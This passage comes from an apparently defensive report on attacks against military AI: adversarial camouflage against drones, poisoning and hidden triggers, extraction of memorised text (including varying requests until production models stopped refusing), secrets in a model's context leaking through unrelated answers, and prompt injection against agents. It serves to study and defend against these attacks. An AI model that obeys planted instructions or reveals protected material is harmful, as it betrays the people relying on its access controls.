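| 60 m | On the roof | Parked, sun | 0.509, 0.746 |
| 60 m | On the roof | Parked, shade | 0.208 |

In digital tests, patches around the car lowered confidence by 86 percent and roof patches by 73 percent. Outdoors the roof patches worked better, so a tester who relied on digital tests alone would have prioritised the weaker attack. Sunlight also weakened the roof patches considerably at 60 metres.

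These ratios don't measure how often the detector missed the car, which depends on the confidence it requires before reporting one. The patch's design may also account for only part of the fall. In the digital test, the designed roof patch lowered the detector's score for finding cars from 56 to 6, but a random pattern lowered it to 20. Most of the drop therefore came from covering the roof at all, which armies have long done with nets. Simulated bad weather cut the score to 34 without any patch.

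Attacks on drones that follow a target have had higher success rates. These drones usually judge distance by the size of the box their software draws around the target. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the box shrink. The drone reacts as if the target were moving away and flies closer, until it crashes or someone can catch it with a net gun. The attack succeeded in every trial on a drone the team had built, where they had full knowledge of the tracking model. It also led to captures or crashes of three commercial drones whose software they couldn't inspect. The trials tested tracking within about 20 metres. If an enemy captures a military drone this way, the deception can also become a leak, because the enemy then has the drone and its model.

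An attacker can also interfere with a sensor instead of painting a target. *Banshee* (2026) describes using sound to disturb a drone's stabilised camera so that its tracking software switches to the wrong object. This worked in 60 percent of in-flight trials against an industrial drone, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the drone's software.

Other recent studies have not settled whether camouflage would work in the field. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) proposes patterns that use a fixed set of colours, like ordinary military camouflage, but explicitly does not claim physical stealth. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that its camouflage greatly reduces detection of people by drones, and notes that most earlier studies neglected real viewing conditions.

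### How seriously to take the warnings

In The Forge, Shaza Arif warns that attacks on military AI could misdirect strikes, disrupt radar, distort supply priorities and cause unintended escalation. She argues that even changes to individual pixels can have serious effects. RAND's results suggest that the pixel-level threat is remote unless the enemy is already inside the network, where it could do more harm in other ways. Arif's essay offers no test data, so it can't show how likely any of these outcomes are.

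The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because RAND studied only one kind of deception, while Arif also worries about false alarms and corrupted data. False alarms may be easier to cause. Wang's team found that many cars keep a detected traffic sign in memory until they have passed it. If a system has 20 separate chances to detect something, a disguise that works 90 percent of the time has only a 12 percent chance of working all 20 times, while a decoy that works 10 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of working at least once. The same arithmetic would apply to a drone that keeps a launcher on its map after one detection.

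For the vehicle recogniser, the aircraft's height matters most. An enemy could plausibly hide a launcher from a small drone at 50 metres, especially with a captured copy of the model, but hiding it from a high-flying aircraft with several sensors is much less plausible. According to *SABER*, a programme description from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the risks remain largely unknown.

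### Poisoning and hidden triggers

Poisoning avoids some of the difficulties of evasion. An evasion pattern has to exploit weaknesses the finished model already has, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the weakness in advance. The attacker can tie it to something large and simple, such as a white stripe across a roof, which a camera can make out from much further away than a printed patch.

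*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) lists eight places where an enemy could attack a battlefield AI system. An enemy could poison the training database or the model, or manipulate the environment so that the force collects misleading training data. For example, the enemy could park trucks with white stripes wherever the force's drones regularly fly. Analysts would correctly label them as trucks, so checking the labels for mistakes would not reveal the plan, but the recogniser might learn that a stripe means "truck". The enemy would then paint stripes on its launchers so that the recogniser mistakes them for trucks.

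Poisoning can also make a model leak more about other people's records. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that poisoning less than 0.1 percent of the training data made attacks such as membership inference 10 to 100 times more effective against chosen records. The attacker adds copies of a record with the wrong label. The model then predicts that label less confidently if the genuine record was also in the training data, which makes it easier to tell whether the record was there.

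To use this attack, an enemy with an unpublished maintenance photograph would have to put copies of it where the recogniser's developers will collect them, which means giving the force the picture. The attack better suits a partner or contractor who already supplies training data and wants to learn what the others supplied.

Feng and Tramèr later tampered with a public model instead of the data (*Privacy Backdoors*, 2024). They altered the model's parameters before a victim downloaded and fine-tuned it, so that it stored individual training examples in a form the attacker could later reconstruct. This complicates the case for transfer learning, which greatly reduced membership leaks in Jebreel and Sánchez's tests. If the enemy prepared the public model, fine-tuning it on secret photographs could expose those photographs to anyone who captures a drone carrying the model.

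### Adversarial training and certified bounds

Radanliev, Santos and Maple, in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, reviewed 78 studies and concluded that no single defence protects every part of an AI system. In adversarial training, the most direct defence, developers attack the model while they train it and teach it the right answers. They choose parameters to minimise:

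the average, over all training examples, of [the largest loss that any allowed change can cause]

RAND's retraining with radar reflectors was a simple version of adversarial training, and it recovered nearly all the lost performance. But this training protects against the changes the developers allowed for, so training against faint pixel noise may do little against a painted roof. It also takes more computing and often lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the owner should measure both.

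A certified bound is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's label for a given picture. For the linear recogniser, the proof is simple. The absolute values of its weights add up to 100, so a launcher with a score of 1.5 keeps its label as long as no pixel changes by more than 1.5 ÷ 100 = 0.015. The attack that shifted each pixel by 0.03 exceeded this limit.

Larger models need a different method, such as randomised smoothing. The software adds random noise to many copies of the picture, labels each copy and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies get the winning label, that label is safe from any change smaller than:

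σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ at 0.25 and p at 90 percent, the limit is about 0.32. If the change is spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, each can change by 0.0032, which is less than one brightness level. Changing a single pixel from black to white would exceed the limit. A supplier can therefore truthfully call a model certified even if it offers no guarantee against paint, so the owner should ask what kind and size of change the certificate covers.

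RAND tested two other defences whose drawbacks outweighed their benefits. The first split the training data to make three models, with two kept in reserve in case the enemy stole one, but these models were weaker and scored 10 to 12 percent under attack instead of 18. The second scrambled the pixels before analysis, which hindered attackers but also reduced normal accuracy by about 20 percent. The team thought analysing each picture at several sizes was more promising, since a patch that works at one scale will probably fail at others.

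### Several sensors

A printed patch does nothing to a radar, so an enemy who has to fool several kinds of sensor at once has a much harder job. How much this helps the defender depends on the rule for combining the sensors' outputs. Suppose an attack makes each of three sensors miss a launcher 20 percent of the time, each raises a false alarm on 5 percent of empty scenes, and their errors are independent. If the system reports a launcher when any one sensor detects it, it misses 0.8 percent of launchers and raises a false alarm on about 14 percent of empty scenes. If all three sensors must agree, it misses about 49 percent of launchers and raises a false alarm on about 0.01 percent of empty scenes.

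| Rule | Launchers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 20% | 5% |
| At least two of three must detect it | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three is enough | 0.8% | 14.3% |

A force that fears hidden launchers will prefer the last rule, but decoys would then work better and analysts would have more false alarms to review.

Sensors don't always fail independently. The RAND team examined a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a simple vote among them would not have saved her. The software also reclassified her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and discarded its record of her movement each time. The team recommends keeping a continuous record of every object, even when its label changes. Arif also recommends independent sensors, but warns that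 tampered data can damage a system that combines them.

### Data provenance and human checks

Data provenance is a record of where each training picture came from and who has handled it since. For downloaded files, developers can store a digital fingerprint when they first check the data, and reject any file whose fingerprint later changes. This stops an attacker who buys an expired web address and replaces its pictures. Fingerprints don't help if the data was bad from the start, as with the striped trucks. The owner can look for bad data by retraining the recogniser, leaving out one source at a time, and checking whether its behaviour changes on particular kinds of picture. The same check applies to public models, because a fingerprint shows only that the file is the one the publisher released.

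People can often spot a bright patch that fools a model, although VFACamou is designed to fool people too. But analysts usually see only what the model reports. In RAND's scenario, people confirm detections but have no time to examine the rest, so they never see a launcher that the model misses. The owner should therefore have analysts check a random sample of the vehicles labelled "truck" and the scenes labelled "empty". If they check 5 percent and would recognise a disguised launcher, they have about a 64 percent chance of catching at least one of 20 sightings.

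Finding one adversarial example is valuable because developers can retrain the model against it. RAND estimates that working out a countermeasure may take days or weeks, but updating the software can then take only hours. Arif points out that constant human review would give up the speed that made AI attractive. Random checks are a reasonable compromise for surveillance, but before a strike, a person should look at the original picture as well as the model's label, because a mistake can't be undone.

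### What GARD produced and what SABER is testing

DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) aimed to build defences against broad classes of attack, because earlier defences tended to work against one method and fail against the next. According to DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*, researchers from IBM, Google, MITRE, Two Six Technologies and the University of Chicago produced public testing tools, a benchmark dataset and training materials. The main tools are Armory, a testbed for running repeatable attacks against a defence, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme. The toolbox covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks, so the recogniser's owner could use it to test for leaks as well as deception.

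GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that some of its tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Two Six Labs' *Open source strategy* explains that the office's testing project, JATIC, continued Armory. JATIC also worked with IBM on a version of the toolbox for defence uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. GARD's lasting product is therefore a way to measure robustness, not a defence that needs no further attention once installed.

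SABER, its successor, moves the testing to real vehicles. Its manager, Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. SABER's red team will combine physical objects, adversarial AI, hacking and electronic warfare. It will first try to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, then try to make a drone fail its reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments.

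The team's effectiveness, R, is:

R = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled for comparison, and the θ values are weights that add up to 1. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 20 to 12 kilometres an hour, which makes P 0.6. If T and C are both 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is about 1.88. Halving the cost raises R to 2.22, an improvement of about 18 percent, although the vehicle is no slower. That nearly meets the programme's 20 percent target for the third experiment. Anyone using SABER's results to judge a system's safety should therefore look at P separately.

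SABER could also help determine how much leaked information matters outside the laboratory. DARPA says in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it will give the red team different amounts of information about each target and compare the effects. The team will also face several sensors, including cameras and laser ranging on the ground vehicle and thermal imaging on the drone.

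The work is still at an early stage. In February, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA does not appear to have published any results, and some may never become public because part of the programme is classified. SABER covers only models that recognise objects and guide vehicles, so it will not show how well the headquarters assistant keeps secrets.

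## Keeping secrets apart in language models

A logistics officer may ask the headquarters AI assistant why a port will close in June but lack access to the classified compartment that contains the reason. Where the system stores the reason partly determines whether the officer learns it anyway.

If a secret is only in the document store, the model can't reveal it until the retrieval software fetches the document that contains it, and ordinary access rules can prevent that. Once the document is in the model's context, it can affect any answer in that conversation. If developers trained the model on the document, the secret may be in the parameters, which all the model's users share.

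### What language models memorise

A language model has memorised a passage if someone can extract it from the model word for word, or nearly so. In the standard test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage from its training data. The passage counts as memorised if the model produces the other 50 exactly.

Researchers showed in 2021 that attackers with only black-box access could extract hundreds of training passages word for word, including rare and sensitive ones. Later work found that models memorise more when they are larger and when passages are repeated more often in the training data, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). In 2023, another team used simple, repetitive prompts to make ChatGPT output training text, although its developers had trained it to be a helpful assistant.

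Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Two models complied at once. For the other two, the team automatically varied the request until each model stopped refusing. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel the team recovered nearly word for word in their most successful runs.

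| Model | Varied requests needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Most of the team's experiments on other books recovered 10 percent or less, even though the team mainly chose books that an earlier study had found heavily memorised. Newer models have since replaced all four that were tested, so the figures are better evidence that refusals can fail than of how much today's models would reveal.

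A famous novel is also an easy target because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet. A secret operation order might appear in the training data only once, though drafts, annexes and forwarded emails often repeat its most important lines. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 percent of their training sequences. If that range applied to 50,000 secret passages, the model would have memorised between 50 and 5,000 of them. The owner can't find out exactly how many by trying to extract them, because a passage may be memorised even if every attempt fails.

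Extraction tests can also give false alarms. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a method that made the model Llama 2 13B reproduce a well-known remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method worked on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. Capable models can copy text from the prompt, so reproducing a text doesn't prove that a model memorised it. The assistant's owner should therefore invent some orders in the usual format, keep them out of the training data, and check whether the model reproduces the real orders more readily than the invented ones.

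The owner should repeat these tests after any fine-tuning, even fine-tuning on harmless material. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning revived word-for-word recall of copyrighted books. For the novel *Gone Girl*, one recall score rose from 6.2 to about 35 in models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

### Training on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Language models were already used to answer questions about classified documents, but they weren't trained on them. Earlier training contracts had covered older image-recognition models and commercially available data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*.

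The plan has several safeguards. The companies would train copies of their models in data centres accredited for classified work, and the Pentagon would remain the only owner of the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The Pentagon would first test how well the models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

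The reported safeguards mainly protect the data from outsiders, and none would stop a model from giving people inside the department information they aren't cleared to see. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, was more worried about such internal leaks than about a leak to the public. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* summarises his view that they could happen if several departments shared one model.

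An analyst who covers Iraq should not read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If a model were trained on both subjects, that analyst could ask it for the real names of agents in Asia. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives this example in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). He now runs Unstructured, an AI infrastructure company that sells an alternative to such training, so he has an interest in stressing the danger. The memorisation research suggests that a model would probably not have memorised every name, but revealing one correct name could get an agent killed.

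There is still good reason to train on secret material, because a model that has learned from past operations could give more detailed advice about similar situations, including ones the public has never heard of. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls the problem "kind of a Catch-22", because a model trained on enough secret material to do its job also contains more of it than is safe.

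It is unclear how far the plan has progressed. In September 2026, Vincent reported on the early use of "military-tuned" models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster. His reported comments were about quality and speed, not about whether companies have begun training on classified data. A company can tune a model for military use by training it on unclassified manuals or by making it refuse less often. The tuned models on GenAI.mil handle only unclassified work, so they aren't evidence that training on secrets has started.

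### Whether filters can separate what training has mixed

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, argue that no filter can guarantee separation once developers have fine-tuned a model on documents with different access rules. They divide the usual defences into three groups:

- **Cleaning the training data.** Developers can remove duplicates and personal details, which makes memorisation less likely. But they can't remove a business strategy or a war plan if learning it is the purpose of the training.
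- **Checking the answers.** Software can block answers that contain identity numbers, codewords or other recognisable patterns. But it can't tell whether an answer comes from a document that this particular user may not read.
- **Changing the training method.** Measures against overfitting strong enough to hide a whole department's secrets would make the model much less useful. Differential privacy has a similar problem, since it protects single records and a compartment may contain thousands.

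The second objection matters most for a military system. A filter might catch the codeword for the operation that closes the port, but it would probably miss a sentence advising the logistics officer to avoid the port in June because the navy will need the berths. That sentence has no secret marking and may not match any training document word for word.

A determined user can get past even a good filter by trying many times. Suppose the filter blocks 99 percent of the answers that would leak a secret. A user who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one leaking answer through, if the filter's errors are independent. If the errors are all of the same kind, a user who finds one gap can keep using it.

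Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose a strict rule that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document used to fine-tune it. This guarantees that the model cannot reveal a fine-tuning document that the user isn't allowed to read.

However, permission lists can be wrong, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge, and a model trained under a wrong list will retain the mistake in its parameters. The rule also doesn't address aggregation. A model trained on the bridge request, the leave notice and the fuel schedule might infer the river crossing, even if its users are allowed to read all three. A military owner would need to decide whether to classify the combination higher than any of the individual documents.

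Microsoft sells a fine-tuning product, Copilot Tuning, that uses this approach, so it also has a commercial interest in the argument. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the product. The weaker claim, that filters can't *guarantee* separation, is hard to dispute. Filters can still stop many accidental leaks, and the owner of an unclassified system might accept the remaining risk. But a compartment exists because someone has already decided that even a few leaks are unacceptable.

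### One model for every combination of access

Under the strict rule, people with different access may need different models. With three compartments, A, B and C, an officer could have access to A, B, C, A and B, A and C, B and C, or all three, which makes seven combinations. For n compartments, the number is:

2ⁿ − 1

An officer's access to n compartments can take 2^n − 1 forms, because each compartment is either open or closed to that officer and the case where all are closed is excluded. Ten compartments therefore allow 1,023 combinations. Clearance levels add far fewer because they are nested. Someone cleared for Top Secret may also read Secret and Confidential material if they need it, so three levels alone would require only three models.

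The owner needs models only for combinations of compartments that people actually hold. A headquarters with 400 officers would need fewer than 400 models, because many officers will have the same access. The owner must also keep the models current. Each compartment belongs to about half of all possible combinations, so if there were ten compartments and a model for every combination, a new document in one compartment would affect 512 models. If each took six hours to fine-tune again, one set of computers would need 128 days. The owner could update the models less often, but officers would then be using models that hadn't been trained on recent orders.

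The alternative is to build fewer models, each of which either learns from fewer documents or serves fewer people. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 documents and 100 officers. All the officers may read 600 of the documents, 40 may also read another 300, and 10 of those 40 may read everything.

| Who may use the model | Documents it can learn from | Officers × documents |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 officers | 600 | 60,000 |
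| 40 officers | 900 | 36,000 |
| 10 officers | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the option with the largest product in the last column when the administrator has no other preference. Finding the best choice can be very slow for large sets of permissions, so their software starts from the existing access lists. For each list, it finds every document that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read them all.

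In this example, the method would choose the model for all 100 officers, which would contain no information from the 100 most restricted documents. That may suit a company that wants to help as many employees as possible. A military headquarters may care more about the ten planners, so the system's owner should set the priorities instead of accepting the option with the largest product.

### Add-on parameters for each compartment

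Developers can avoid copying the whole model by training an adapter, a small set of add-on parameters, for each compartment. In the common method, called LoRA, the original parameters stay fixed. If W is one of the model's large grids of parameters, the adapted model uses:

W + B × A

Developers train only B and A, two much narrower grids. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million parameters. With a width of 16, B and A together contain about 131,000, or 0.8 percent as many.

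The software can load several adapters together, so ten compartments require ten adapters instead of 1,023 models. An officer with access to A and C gets the general model plus those two adapters. A similar system called AdapterSwap uses a separate adapter for each access level, but developers have to maintain all of them, according to *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025).

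The owner still has to test combinations of adapters. Two adapters that work well separately may interfere with each other, and neither was trained on the other's documents. An officer with access to both compartments may therefore get worse answers to questions that connect them than a model trained on both would give. Testing every combination would again mean 1,023 cases, though the owner could start with the combinations that officers have access to.

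How a system chooses an adapter matters as much as how developers train the adapter. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes LOCKET, in which a key in the user's prompt unlocks an adapter. In tests on data that included company emails and court cases, models given the right key performed about as well as unprotected ones. Without a valid key, they revealed much less personal information. LOCKET's designers say that it controls which adapter responds but not what that adapter has learned. They also say that its adapter selection still needs strengthening against attackers who tailor their methods to it.

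A key in a prompt works like a password, and an officer might share it or leave it in a conversation history. A military system should instead check the officer's account and use ordinary software outside the model to load only the permitted adapters. No prompt can then unlock the forbidden parameters, because they aren't loaded.

Separating secrets inside a single set of parameters is harder. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers can hardly ever separate restricted knowledge from a model's general abilities without damaging the model. For example, a compartment's documents about a port teach the model facts about that port, but also vocabulary and reasoning that it uses elsewhere.

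### Secrets that affect harmless answers

A model can still leak secrets that were kept out of its parameters if the system puts them in the context and relies on the model not to mention them. Two studies from 2026 suggest that a secret in the context can affect answers on unrelated subjects, even when the model obeys an instruction not to reveal it.

Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused every direct request in 160 attempts. The team then gave the models harmless tasks and trained small decoding models to guess the number from the answers. The team trained each decoder by giving the target model numbers they had chosen and recording how its answers changed.

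| Length of the secret | Best result | Result from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 100% of numbers (Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1% |
| 4 digits | 82% of numbers (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of individual digits (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 10% |

These are the best results from many combinations of tasks and decoders. Gemini 3.1 Pro's best result for whole four-digit numbers was 44 percent, and two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked little or nothing at that length. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, while open-ended requests and longer conversations leaked almost nothing.

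Fairoze and colleagues think the models leak because they avoid the secret too carefully. Suppose a model is protecting the number 47 and someone asks it for 500 random two-digit numbers. If it chose evenly among the 100 possibilities, any particular number would have only a 0.7 percent chance of never appearing, so a missing 47 would stand out. The team measures this avoidance as:

suppression = 1 − (how often the model produces the secret ÷ how often it would by chance)

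A score of 1 means the model never produces the secret, and 0 means it does so as often as chance. Models with higher scores generally leaked more, though this was mainly because the two resistant models scored much lower than the rest. The decoders couldn't recover other numbers in the context that the models hadn't been told to protect.

Stronger instructions made some leaks worse. The decoder identified 5 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's secret digits when the instruction was short, no better than guessing, and 64 percent when it was long and emphatic. An owner who writes "never mention 0430" in the assistant's standing instructions may therefore make the time of an attack easier to discover. Removing the time from the context would be safer.

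Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested words instead of numbers. They gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories. A second model then read two stories and chose the one written with a particular secret word in the context, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the share of correct choices under two instructions.

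| Model | Told not to reveal or hint at the word | Told to avoid anything associated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

Without an instruction to keep the word secret, the choices were correct 97 to 100 percent of the time for four of the five models tested this way. Telling those models not to reveal it lowered the figure considerably but didn't remove the word's influence. The instruction made no difference for Claude Opus 4.6.

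Scores far below 50 percent also indicate a leak. When a model conspicuously avoids a subject, its story seems less related to the secret word than the other story does, and the guesser picks the wrong one. A reader who knew that GPT-5.4 had received the stronger instruction could reverse the guesser's choices and be right 91 percent of the time. The stronger instruction did make it harder to name the word without being given a choice, as correct guesses fell from 45 in 210 trials to 2.

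Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models leak, but the evidence for Gemini 2.5 Pro is weaker. Its result of 44.6 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing, and in another test, where the model was given a secret word for only one of the two stories, the result was no better than chance. Smaller models leaked little, while several larger ones leaked heavily. Short jokes leaked nothing because the models told much the same jokes whatever the secret was. Most five-paragraph essays didn't leak either.

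### How closely these secrets resemble military ones

Both studies used artificial secrets, each a single number or word. A military document contains many related facts, and a long context might hide the influence of any one of them. The headquarters assistant mostly writes summaries and routine messages, which give it less freedom than a short story. The essay results suggest that such writing may leak less, but neither study tested a realistic operation order.

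Some military secrets, however, resemble the artificial ones in these studies. An eight-digit grid reference locates a target to within 10 metres inside a known 100-kilometre square. The first digit alone narrows the position to a strip 10 kilometres wide. Fairoze and colleagues' best decoder always recovered the first digit of an eight-digit number from Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack time has four digits, but if commanders always attack on the hour or half hour, there are only 48 possibilities. The studies don't show whether models would avoid such structured values as they avoid random numbers.

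An enemy may also have narrowed the possibilities before it reads any of the model's writing. For example, it may have two likely river crossings left and want to know which one the assistant has read about, a problem that resembles Holtzman and West's test. If the enemy could identify the right crossing from a single message 79 percent of the time, a majority vote over three messages would be right about 89 percent of the time, provided the errors were independent. The test used stories about violins, so it can't establish that a military message would be as informative.

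To use a number decoder, the attacker also needs to know how long the secret is and which model is in use, and to have a set of answers written while the secret was in the context. An officer could collect those answers from a shared assistant with the secret in its standing instructions. Someone outside the headquarters who receives one email is much less likely to succeed.

Users' questions and uploads can leak in the same way. RAND's *Input Extraction* describes attacks that infer this material from a model's outputs, and rates both their difficulty and their potential harm as moderate to high. RAND also calls them model inversion attacks, a name that other researchers use for reconstructing training data. A planner might give a model a secret route, ask it for an unclassified packing list, and send the list to a contractor. The list could still reflect the route, so it is safer to request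 the list in a new conversation that doesn't contain the route.

### Filtering documents before the model reads them

The alternative to asking a model to keep a secret is to withhold the document from it. Retrieval software can do this in four steps:

1. The system identifies the user and looks up their clearance and compartments.
2. It limits the search to documents that this user may open.
3. It adds the most relevant passages from those documents to the model's context.
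4. The model answers from those passages and its general knowledge.

When the logistics officer asks about the port, the search excludes the restricted document, so the model never receives it. The officer therefore can't prompt the model to reveal the document's contents, and the answer can't contain subtle traces of them. This works only if the model's parameters don't contain the secret either.

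Some systems search everything, let the model read the results and only then check the answer, which brings back all the weaknesses of output filters. Even a refusal can reveal too much. If the assistant says it has withheld three documents about the port, the officer learns that the port has some secret importance, so the owner should normally make withheld documents look the same as missing ones.

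The military calls the wider goal multi-level security. *Why Multi-Level Security Is Critical in the Air Force's Push* (Collins, 2026) cites NIST's definition, under which information at different classification levels shares one system but each user sees only what they are cleared to see. The US Air Force has made automating multi-level security a priority. Collins also cites Ron Wilcom of Clarity Business Solutions, who recommends one searchable index with strong filters based on each user's attributes. He argues that separate stores can complicate the work and lose useful context.

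A single index is more convenient than separate stores, but one mistake in its filters could expose every compartment. To limit the damage from such a mistake, the owner could use one index for ordinary Secret documents and keep a few especially sensitive compartments in their own stores. The index should have the same classification as the documents, because it represents each passage as a list of numbers that captures the passage's meaning, and researchers have recovered sensitive attributes from such lists.

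Filtering also depends on correct markings. If 1 percent of 100,000 passages are marked too low, 1,000 passages are open to people who shouldn't see them. An officer browsing folders might never come across one, but a search tool will find it as soon as someone asks a relevant question. Before connecting the assistant to an old archive, the owner should have specialists check a sample of its markings.

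The software must account for everyone who will receive the answer. If a colonel asks the assistant to draft a message to a coalition partner, an assistant that checks only the colonel's clearance could use documents that the partner may not read. Bhatt and colleagues would allow only documents that both people may open, unless the colonel explicitly approves an exception. They would allow no exceptions for an assistant that sends messages without review. This rule would also limit what an outsider could obtain by planting instructions in a message.

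Some suppliers already sell filtered retrieval to the US government. German reports that 14,000 teams across 27 agencies subscribe to one such platform, Ask Sage. Many of these systems delete questions and answers when a session ends, which keeps one user's secrets out of another's conversation. In April 2026, GenAI.mil couldn't search secure outside databases of secret files.

The table compares the main arrangements.

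| Arrangement | What it protects | What can still go wrong | What it costs analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each combination of access | Secrets in the parameters | Wrong permission lists, aggregation | Models that go out of date, or none for small groups |
| Separate adapter for each compartment | Secrets in the parameters | The system loads the wrong adapter | Possibly weaker answers across compartments |
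| Retrieval filtered by clearance | Secrets in the context and the store | Wrong labels, aggregation | Answers based on only a few passages at a time |

For most uses of the headquarters assistant, filtered retrieval is the best starting point. New documents are available at once, and when an officer loses access to a compartment, the next search can reflect the change. The model should not be fine-tuned on documents that some of its users are not allowed to read. The main disadvantage of this approach is that the model may not understand a specialised field as well as a fine-tuned model would. It may also miss a pattern spread over thousands of reports, because it reads only the passages that the search selects. If a small team needs those abilities and all its members have the same access, a separate model or adapter for that team may be worth the expense.

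Every arrangement that keeps the compartment closed also keeps useful information from the logistics officer, who might send a convoy to a port that will be unavailable in June. More capable software can't remove this conflict, because the officer isn't allowed to know why the port will be unavailable. Someone with access to the compartment can write a short notice saying that the port will be unavailable in June, decide that the notice is safe to release, and put it in the ordinary store. The assistant can then warn the officer without having access to the secret.

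## Stopping planted instructions from making AI agents leak

Filtering documents by clearance limits what the headquarters assistant can read for each officer, but not what it does with those documents afterwards, and the assistant is an agent that can send messages. In a prompt injection attack, someone who can't open a secret file plants instructions in an ordinary one, then waits for the assistant to read it on behalf of an officer who can open both files.

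### Why a model confuses instructions with data

A language model receives the system prompt, the officer's question and a contractor's email as one sequence of tokens, and it processes all of them with the same parameters. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to give the system prompt and the user more weight than retrieved documents. This training makes the model more likely to ignore instructions in the email, but nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will.

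Ordinary software has a more reliable solution to a similar problem. When a website looks up a customer's name in a database, it can send the command and the name separately. The database then never runs the name as a command, whatever the customer typed. Today's commercial language models have no separate channel for commands.

Legitimate work can also require an assistant to follow instructions in a document, as when an officer asks it to carry out the tasks listed in a brigade's order. A model that ignored every retrieved instruction would fail at this job, so the model has to work out which instructions the officer would want it to follow. A careful attacker will make the planted text look like part of the job.

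The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026), a report for US state and local governments, warns that attackers are already testing prompt injection as a way to steal sensitive information. Training a model to resist such attacks helps but doesn't give enough protection, according to a summary of the report in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*.

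Liav Caspi, a former member of the Israeli military's cyberwarfare unit, told Defense News that organisations can't fully prevent prompt injection and should limit the damage it can do. Caspi co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger. OpenAI has an incentive to play it down, but its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

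### The three things a leak needs

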